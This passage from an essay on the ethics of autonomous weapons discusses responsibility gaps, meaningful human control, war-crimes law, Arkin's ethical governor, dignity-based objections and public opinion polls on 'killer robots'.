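2. The programmers cannot answer for the choices of a machine that learns and decides for itself, because they can neither predict nor control those choices.
3. The commander cannot answer for them, because the orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
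5. There are no other candidates, so nobody can fairly answer for the deaths.
6. Using such a machine in war is therefore wrong.

| | What they knew | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | That the machine would learn and might attack the wrong people | Its original program, its testing and their warnings to the buyer |
| Commander | The orders, and any risks the makers had disclosed | Whether, when and where to launch it |
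| Machine | That the soldiers were surrendering | Whether to bomb them |

Only the machine had detected the surrender and could have spared the soldiers. Sparrow does not think this makes it guilty, because punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to pity. If a future machine could suffer like that, it would count as a person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

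Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. A second, practical reason is that war crimes would go unpunished if nobody could be held responsible for them.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, as with artillery shells that may land off target. The autonomous weapons described so far attack whatever matches a stored signature or a trained model and have no aims of their own. By that reasoning, the Harpy and probably the V2U are closer to artillery than to the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

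### What a commander answers for

Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that a machine must be either a tool or a moral agent. If it is an agent, it is responsible for what it does, and switching it off might wrong it. If it is not, its behaviour results from human decisions stored in software, much like the output of office workers following procedures. The people who made those decisions are responsible for any harm they should have foreseen and could have avoided. If nobody could have foreseen the death, it is an accident like any other weapon failure.

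Sparrow replies that child soldiers do fall in between, because they make real choices that their commanders do not control, yet are too young to bear full responsibility. This is a fair objection to Robillard, but it does not excuse the commander. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. A commander can be at fault without being as cruel as Kony, just as an adult who hands a learner the car keys and walks away is negligent even if the trip has an innocent purpose.

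Another reply distinguishes a commander's control over a particular death from control over a risk. It comes from one of several philosophers cited in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) who deny that responsibility gaps arise. An officer who sends a drone to attack enemy vehicles in a valley does not control which vehicle it hits. But the officer does control whether the drone endangers any vehicle there, because there would be no attack without the order. Similarly, a man who rolls a boulder down a hill onto a busy road cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not choose the victim. On this view, the officer must at least explain why the risk was worth taking, even if taking it was reasonable and blame would be unfair.

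This reply considerably weakens the third premise. The officer is responsible for imposing a risk of death, which is less than Sparrow wanted, but armies and courts already accept this standard for artillery. Sparrow can reject it for drones only if the machines make choices that are truly their own, and present weapons do not make such choices.

Königs also challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps, which he defines as cases where a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. But people are still to blame if they use an autonomous system maliciously, recklessly or negligently. Believers therefore have to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs finds that they have not done so.

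In practice, responsibility is more likely to be lost among many people. Suppose an engineer trains a recognition model on summer pictures because no others are available. A tester certifies it in clear weather and does not mention snow in the certificate. An officer who has seen only the certificate uses the weapon in January, and it destroys a passenger bus. Each does a reasonable job with the information they have, and the fault lies in what they fail to pass on. Königs sets this "problem of many hands" aside because it also arises without autonomous machines. That is a good reason not to blame autonomy for the problem, but the problem remains when the weapon is autonomous.

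### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. They compare a weapon to a bridge. If a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is at fault. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge meets a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, any deaths may be nobody's fault.

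For weapons, a public authority would set the standard, engineers would build to it and commanders would stay within the stated limits. Simpson and Müller say the standard could in principle permit a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. They would require that the weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

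One objection is that such weapons protect one side's soldiers at the expense of the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
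| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it seems unfair because a million people face five times their original danger. Reducing the risk unequally leaves everyone safer than before. Autonomous weapons would resemble the unequal reduction if they took soldiers on one side out of danger and also reduced the danger to civilians on the other.

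The reasoning is sound if the conditions hold, but it is hard to show that they do, because that requires error rates for both machines and human forces in the same kind of fighting, which accident records do not provide. A weapon could also lower the risk to civilians in each attack but raise it over a whole war. If it halves the chance of killing a civilian in each attack but is so cheap that an army attacks three times as often, the total danger to civilians rises by half. Simpson and Müller themselves call it a serious objection that such weapons may make going to war too easy.

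Some philosophers would fill the responsibility gap by having designers, builders and commanders personally agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, including things they could not foresee. Their agreement would have to be voluntary and well informed, so it could not simply come with a rank. Even then, supporters would allow this arrangement only for weapons that are not meant to kill, because with lethal ones people would be gambling with other people's lives.

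A promise of this kind would give relatives someone to question, but it would not make punishment fair, since agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable event does not make anyone guilty of it. A junior officer may also not be free to refuse. And the ban on lethal gambles seems too broad, because a gunner firing artillery also accepts some risk of killing people unintentionally.

It may not matter much if some responsibility gaps remain. Königs is not convinced that they would encourage harmful behaviour or violate the rules of just conduct in war. On his definition of a gap, people can still be blamed for carelessness, so they still have a reason to be careful. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap nobody needs to worry about is a contradiction in terms. Much of this dispute is about words, since Königs says he would deny that there are any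 gaps if "gap" means a troubling absence of responsibility.

The disagreement with Sparrow is more substantial, but narrower than it looks. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. It would be hard to condemn on that ground a carefully tested weapon that kills the wrong people once in 10,000 attacks, and much easier to condemn one that often does so for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Even a blameless army can owe the victims' families an explanation and compensation.

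Sparrow's point about respect does not depend on who is blamed, and he later emphasized it more in *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016).

### Blaming the nearest operator

After an accident, the more common injustice may be that the wrong person gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors over the design of their systems.

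The officer who unknowingly set off the Patriot launch that killed the Navy pilot Nathan White would be easy to blame, but other people had chosen the automatic mode, the training and the radar software. An intelligence officer who approves names from a list in 20 seconds each is in a similar position, signing off on the strike when other people have largely determined the pace and the evidence.

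Elish's idea explains where blame tends to go, but it does not show that operators are always innocent. The Stark's officers had over an hour of accurate warnings and did not use their working weapons. One test is whether the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the death. If not, most of the responsibility belongs to people higher up.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most urgent danger is that senior commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Commanders might blame their own decisions on the software, and manufacturers might blame theirs on the operator.

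### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want a rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even the rule's supporters disagree about what it requires. Some think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning beforehand can be enough.

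Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the phrase a more exact meaning, based on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions. They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts changed in a way that gave those people a reason not to attack, the system would not attack.
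- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking requires more than a good record, because a system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

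Suppose the captain of an Aegis ship activates Auto-Special with a rule to fire at low, fast objects that approach from the east and send no friendly reply. The captain wants to fire at such objects because they are probably missiles about to hit the ship.

| What is out there | Does the captain have a reason to fire? | Does the rule fire? | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile at 5 metres | Yes | Yes | Works |
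| Airliner at 10,000 metres | No | No | Works |
| Friendly fighter, low and fast, with a broken transponder | No | Yes | Fails |
| False track created by radar clutter | No | Yes, if it fits the rule | Fails |

The captain can improve tracking without changing the software. Ordering friendly aircraft to return from the west makes the third case much less likely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same approach for driverless cars, because driving in dedicated lanes takes less judgement. They do not say how reliable tracking has to be, because that depends on the setting. Auto-Special's tracking could therefore be reliable enough in open ocean during a missile attack but not beside a busy airport.

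Tracing is fairly strong on such a ship, because the captain has approved the rule, watched the crew test it against local traffic and can expect to answer for what it does. It is weaker for the software that turns echoes into tracks. Suppose the software's engineers know how often it creates false tracks but consider the decision to fire the Navy's responsibility, while the captain accepts responsibility but believes false tracks almost never happen. Then nobody both understands the software and feels responsible for its use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a responsibility gap does arise in that situation. Better training for the captain on false tracks could close the gap.

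On this account, a captain may have more control over a missile launch that no one approved than an intelligence officer has over a bombing he approved in 20 seconds. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from those to which users hand over their will, and argues that the first kind can stay under meaningful control without supervision. A carefully written Auto-Special rule extends the captain's will, but an officer who approves names without examining them has largely handed his over.

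An attack can be under human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town to gain an advantage may meet both conditions for control, and is guilty partly because of that control.

### Criminal law and the state

To convict someone of a war crime, courts usually require a more culpable state of mind than carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires that defendants meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader test in the Galić case in 2003, holding that recklessness, but not negligence, could make an attack on civilians a war crime.

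Criminal responsibility for an autonomous weapon's attack can depend on whether its user knew that it would hit civilians or only that it might. Users often know the odds but not the outcome. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search for targets along a road where two out of three of its alarms will be false. If the officer has read the test results and the drone will attack many times, the officer practically knows that it will hit civilians. If one alarm in 1,000 is false, the officer knows only that it might. Launching the drone could still be reckless if there was no good military reason for it, but a conviction under the Rome Statute's general rule would be difficult.

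Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order. It has three main elements: the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to prevent or punish it. It may not cover killings by autonomous weapons, because a machine cannot form a criminal intention, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. Spadaro adds in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine depends on a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a subordinate. The doctrine still applies if human subordinates misuse an autonomous weapon and their commander ignores it.

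In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. The proposal is compatible with Spadaro's objection, because a military can require its officers to supervise weapons as diligently as they supervise soldiers, even if a court cannot treat the weapons as soldiers. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other criminal-law doctrines that might fill the gap.

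States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under a rule that dates back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation if they break the laws of war, even if nobody identifies which programmer or officer was at fault. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not break those laws, and states often pay without admitting a violation. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

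| How the weapon came to kill civilians | Moral blame | Individual war crime | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted it to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The commander knew of a serious, unjustified risk | Yes | Depends on the court's test | Yes |
| The commander carelessly ignored the test results | Yes | Usually not | Probably |
| Everyone took reasonable care | No | No | Usually not |

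The legal gap is therefore wider than the moral one, and it mostly concerns carelessness. It also existed before autonomous weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, but it brought no criminal charges and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common because they shift the important mistakes from the moment of firing to the months of design and testing, when criminal intent is even rarer.

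National military law can punish some of this conduct through offences such as dereliction of duty. A government could also make it an offence to field a weapon without testing it properly. Foreign victims would still have little power to start a case themselves, since courts generally do not let them sue another state over its armed forces' actions in war. They usually depend on their own government to press the claim.

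## Whether a machine may decide to kill

It might be wrong to let an autonomous weapon choose whom to kill even if a commander accepted full responsibility for everything it did. Many critics think it would be wrong even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks fewer mistakes would be a moral reason to build it.

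### Machines without fear or revenge

Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave better than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly. One reason is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a speeding car because waiting could be fatal, but a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it to a bomber. A robot also feels no rage when a comrade dies, and it need not interpret evidence to fit a feared threat, as the crew of the Vincennes probably did. Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors, combine more information before firing and report crimes by the soldiers working beside them.

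Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from an anonymous survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had needlessly hit or kicked a civilian or damaged civilian property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops who were very angry were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to have mistreated civilians.

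These answers support Arkin's claim that anger makes people behave worse. They are weaker evidence about wrongful killing, because the questions about the troops' own misconduct covered hitting people and damaging property, and there was no comparison with robots on the same patrols.

Soldiers can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a course of 60 to 90 minutes in which unit leaders in Iraq showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their soldiers. In one brigade, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers surveyed before the course reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 5 per cent of 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and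 since heavy combat was the best predictor of misconduct, a decline in fighting could explain part of the change. Even so, a future robot should have to perform better than well-trained soldiers, rather than just better than the troops of 2006.

An autonomous weapon should also have to do better than remotely piloted drones. A pilot in Nevada is in no danger from a speeding car in Iraq and can wait before firing, so the advantage Arkin sees in not having to protect oneself does not require autonomy. Arkin replies that distance creates its own moral problem, because people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of the dead as human.

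### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed software called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons, and works like this:

1. It turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital". An identification counts only if its certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
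2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm low. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

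Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype in a computer simulation. In one scenario a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

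The drone also carried Hellfire missiles, which in the simulation endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. But a Hellfire was only 20 per cent effective against a convoy, while the bomb was 90 per cent effective. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries a less effective one only if it cannot find an acceptable release point. Whether it would endanger the taxi to hit the convoy therefore depended on a table that matched five levels of military importance with four levels of civilian harm, and its values were invented for the demonstration.

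This design lets officers and lawyers read the table and argue about it before anyone is in danger. But the governor depends on the drone first telling soldiers from civilians correctly, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems" still to solve. If the drone's software mistakes mourners for soldiers, and no map marks the field as a cemetery, the governor may approve the attack.

Sparrow objects that ethics is not a set of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. A weapon could ask a human for help in hard cases, but Sparrow thinks recognising a hard case takes as much moral judgment as resolving it. This is convincing when a wounded man lies beside his rifle and may or may not still be fighting, but less so when a bomb's blast radius overlaps a hospital on a map, because a computer can detect the overlap without understanding why hospitals matter.

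*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that a human might also override a weapon whose governor has stopped it from firing, although Arkin's design would warn the operator of a possible war crime. The US Army funded Arkin's research, but he told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get "little or no feedback".

### The duty to spare soldiers needless risk

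A second argument for delegation starts from what commanders owe their own troops. The philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk holds that it is wrong for a commander to expose soldiers to deadly danger if a good aim can be achieved just as well without doing so. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Strawser used the principle in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones in a just war, as the latest in a line of weapons from spears to aircraft.

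The principle justifies replacing an onboard pilot with a remote one. Because a remote pilot is already safe, it does not by itself justify letting the aircraft decide to kill. Strawser does not want to remove people from that decision. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he says of autonomous drones, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

Remote control does not always keep soldiers safe. Drone crews in Ukraine often work within reach of enemy fire, and if jamming stops their drones, a commander may have to send infantry instead. In such cases the duty to protect soldiers is a reason to use autonomous weapons, but not a sufficient one. That duty applies only when other things are equal, and they are not equal if the weapon is more likely than the infantry to kill bystanders.

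### Fewer errors and more strikes

If pilots carry out 100 strikes and 4 per cent hit the wrong people, that is 4 strikes. A machine with an error rate of 2 per cent will hit the wrong people in 20 of 1,000 strikes. Its total will be lower than the pilots' only if the army uses it for fewer than 200 strikes.

Whether fewer errors would mean fewer deaths, as Arkin infers, therefore depends on what limits the number of strikes. If the army wants to destroy 96 particular vehicles and then stop, pilots will need about 100 strikes and make 4 mistakes, while the machine will need 98 and make 2. But if the limit is a shortage of pilots or the public's fear of casualties, a cheap weapon that needs no pilots removes that limit, and the number of strikes can rise. Autonomy would also add to a temptation that political leaders already face. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing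 by Remote Control*, writes that remotely controlled weapons are especially attractive to democratic leaders whose citizens do not want to die for the leaders' aims.

The number of wrongful strikes is also an incomplete measure of harm. If each of the pilots' 4 mistakes kills ten people with a large bomb, and each of the machine's 20 kills two with a small warhead, both campaigns kill 40 people by mistake. The extra strikes may also replace more harmful operations. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's ground operations, which were more destructive. Sparrow rightly replies that people who must face one threat or the other have not freely consented to either, but their preference would still be evidence about which did more harm.

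Sparrow also rejects the idea that a weapon only has to do better than soldiers. A soldier who deliberately or carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that others kill three. But the errors of a well-tested weapon are more like a careful gunner's honest mistakes, unless a commander sends it somewhere it is known to fail.

### Judgment and dignity

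The remaining objections would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes and did not lead to more strikes. The philosopher Peter Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. A defendant facing execution is entitled to have human beings consider the case, and a computer that convicted fewer innocent people would not satisfy that right. Asaro argues that taking a life also requires someone to judge that this killing is justified in these circumstances. A machine can apply a rule but cannot judge whether the rule makes sense in a particular case, so when a machine decides, nobody has made the required judgment.

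Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, because a machine can only treat its target as an object to sort and dispose of. He wrote that the machine's victims have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Renic and Schwarz quote this passage with approval in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023).

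The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because people exercise the judgment earlier, when they write the targeting rules the weapons carry out. CAPTOR mines worked this way, and soldiers have long practised "reconnaissance by fire", shooting into a place where the enemy might be, without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that CAPTOR chose among far fewer kinds of target than the weapons that worry critics. They add that a soldier who fires blindly into a wood still understands what it means to kill someone.

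That is a real difference, but it doesn't help the person in the wood, who has no more chance to appeal to the soldier than to a machine. The same is true of people under artillery fire or bombing. Asaro's comparison with a trial has a similar weakness, because armies may kill enemy soldiers without considering each one's case. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that people stretch the word "dignity" too far in this debate, and that death from an autonomous weapon need not be more degrading than death from a piloted one. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes these weapons, also warns that dignity has several conflicting meanings and advises critics not to rely on it alone.

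Heyns's argument is much stronger where a human attacker would have been close enough to see a raised hand. A robot guarding a road at night would remove the chance that a human sentry might have shown mercy, while a drone that replaced a bombardment would remove very little chance of mercy.

### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat one another as persons even in war. A soldier may shoot at an enemy because of what that enemy is doing, but must not treat him as a mere obstacle. Autonomous weapons seem to break this rule because nobody decides that the particular person they kill should die.

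Sparrow doubts that autonomous weapons are wrong simply because their users do not know whom they will kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who will die there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If people who use missiles and mines can still respect those they kill, so can an officer who sends out an autonomous drone, as long as the drone is only a tool.

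Sparrow's own objection is that sending the drone expresses contempt. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Custom partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow interprets public hostility to killer robots as a widespread feeling that using them shows it too. He admits that an argument from custom is weaker than many critics would like. It would lose much of its force if people became used to the weapons.

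Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. In their response to Sparrow, they add that if a commander may send soldiers, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is compatible with respect (Jenkins and Purves 2016). This is a strong reply about civilians, but Sparrow is also concerned about the enemy soldiers, whom the weapon kills on purpose. An army would then have to weigh a more respectful death for those soldiers against the lives of bystanders. It is hard to see how a commander who chose the more respectful death could justify that choice to a bystander's family.

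### Acting for reasons and holding fire

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a different objection, that killing someone rightly involves doing it because it is justified. They imagine a racist who joins an army for the chance to kill people he hates, but who fights in a just war and obeys every rule. Most people would think there was something wrong with sending him if a better-motivated soldier was available, even if both would fire the same shots. They argue that a machine, though not racist, does not act for good reasons either, because it has no reasons of its own.

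One reply is that a rifle has no reasons either, and people judge the soldier who fires it. If an autonomous weapon is a tool, the relevant reasons are the commander's, which may be good. The objection is stronger against a weapon that makes many choices its commander could not have foreseen, since the commander cannot have had reasons for each of them. Even then, better motives would justify only a limited number of extra deaths, much as most patients would choose a greedy surgeon over a kind one if the greedy surgeon saved more lives.

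The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus emphasises the human ability not to shoot. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in range and did not fire, partly because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Killing him would have been lawful. A machine will fire once its conditions for firing are met, but a human being can see that the rules allow a shot and still decide against it, out of pity or for no clear reason.

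Arkin supplies evidence that such restraint may be common. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of about 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin presents this as a difficulty in making people fight, but Leveringhaus could count some of it as mercy. Historians have since doubted the figures, and some men may have held fire out of fear rather than pity. But if even a small part of the reluctance to kill is real, machines that replaced soldiers would kill people whom the soldiers would have spared.

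A human soldier can depart from the rules to spare a lawful target, but can also break them to shoot a prisoner. Nobody has established which happens more often, and the answer probably depends on the army.

Engineers could build some restraint into the weapon, for example by having it hold fire when a target is unarmed and running away. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel objects that a person whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack has not chosen to obey the law, and that a person who gets used to such a weapon may no longer really be following the law at all. This is a reasonable worry about the character of armies, but the people spared would still be better off.

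### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz reject Arkin's assumption that passion is the main cause of atrocity. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. Officials put people into a category that made them targets, and each participant did a small, routine part of the work. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They also removed women and children whose presence might sustain the guerrillas. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage the same habits. Software reduces people to data that fit a category, and its operators gradually stop feeling that they are killing anyone.

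A weapon without emotions would not necessarily be humane, because a machine that feels no hatred will still carry out a hateful policy. Arkin's own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, punishment and a belief that the killing is useful. An ethical governor, software meant to block unlawful attacks, would prevent such crimes only if the government that ordered them had also programmed it to forbid them.

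The historical comparison is weaker as a prediction. People designed and carried out the drives in South Africa, and the cruelty came from deciding that a whole population was a target. Systems can also restrain violence, and Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the laws of war themselves standardise conduct. Their description fits the reported use of Lavender in Gaza better than it fits many autonomous weapons, even though officers there formally approved each name. Schwarz and Renic make a similar complaint about Project Maven, where an operator could reportedly approve as many as 80 targets an hour. The danger they describe comes from classifying people in bulk, whether or not a person approves each target.

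### Missiles, vehicles and people

These objections apply very unevenly to different weapons. The table assumes that each weapon hits what its users want it to hit.

| Objection | Ship's defence against missiles | Weapon aimed at crewed military vehicles | Weapon aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody judges the particular killing | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Victims cannot appeal for mercy | Does not apply | Applies weakly, since attackers seldom see the crew | Applies strongly at close range |
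| Death by machine expresses contempt | Does not apply | Applies, though custom may condemn it less | Applies |
| The machine has no reasons of its own | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| The machine cannot choose to hold fire | Does not apply | Applies when a crew gives up | Applies |
| Software sorts people into categories | Does not apply | Applies weakly | Applies strongly |

A cruise missile has nobody on board, so destroying one wrongs no one. The moral danger in automatic missile defence is that the target may turn out to be an airliner or a friendly jet, which is a problem of accuracy, not dignity. If a captain sets the same system to fire at piloted aircraft, that use belongs in the middle column.

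Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, rather than military vehicles. This distinction looks artificial at first, because attacking a tank kills its crew too. Most of the objections in the table apply to both kinds of weapon.

The distinction between attacking vehicles and attacking people is easier to defend as a way of protecting people whom nobody should attack. A tank is plainly a weapon, whereas a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. Sparrow accepts that machines may become reliable at finding submarines, aircraft and tanks in a limited area, perhaps more reliable than people. Soldiers can also escape a weapon that attacks only tanks by leaving their tank, but a weapon that recognises them by their bodies or clothing may pursue them even after they have given up.

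This protection is imperfect. A crew that gets no warning has no time to leave. Sparrow also points out that a warship with its guns destroyed and its whole crew working to keep it afloat is no longer a threat, yet may look the same on radar as one ready to fight. The distinction provides little protection when the vehicle is an ordinary lorry, because armies and civilians use the same models. Targeting lorries therefore involves guessing who is inside, much as targeting people involves guessing who they are.

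## What the public, soldiers and AI researchers think

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons sometimes appeal to public feeling. Sparrow, for example, treats public hostility to killer robots as a sign that using them expresses contempt for the enemy. Pollsters have measured this hostility for more than a decade. They usually find that more people oppose weapons that choose their own targets than support them, but the margin depends heavily on the question, and on some questions supporters outnumber opponents.

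### The Ipsos polls

The best-known figures come from three online polls that the research company Ipsos ran for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, whose targets humans choose. They then said how they felt about using such weapons in war.

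Opposition to fully autonomous weapons rose from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). The last large round covered 20,505 people in 28 countries from November 2020 to January 2021. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives almost the same result, with 61 per cent opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 17 per cent without an opinion. Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 per cent. India was the only country where a majority, 56 per cent, supported the weapons.

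Of the opponents, who could give more than one reason, two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent said they might malfunction. Those who gave the first, moral reason made up about 40 per cent of everyone polled.

The 61 per cent figure is an average across countries that isn't weighted by population, so India counts for no more than Norway. In ten of the countries, including India, China and Russia, the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) puts opposition at 62 per cent, or 75 per cent excluding the 17 per cent of respondents who were unsure.

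### Changing the question

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about these weapons and found that 55 per cent opposed them, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Like Ipsos, Carpenter did not describe a situation in which an army might want the weapons.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Carpenter criticised the study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), and Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Horowitz's results are compatible with those of surveys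 that ask about the weapons without describing a situation. Such surveys record people's first reaction, while his scenarios record what people would accept if the weapons did save soldiers' lives. Advocates and critics dispute whether they would.

Gallup found the same effect of rivalry in a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group concerned with American competitiveness. Of the Americans polled, 48 per cent opposed their country's development of autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53 per cent supported it and 32 per cent opposed it. The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but the published result is about other nations in general.

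Some defenders of the weapons blame public opposition on films and on the phrase "killer robots". Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this on 1,000 Americans and described the results on the political science site Good Authority. Calling the weapons killer robots made no difference. Half the sample answered questions about science-fiction films before giving their opinion and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference overall. People who had seen many such films were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first.

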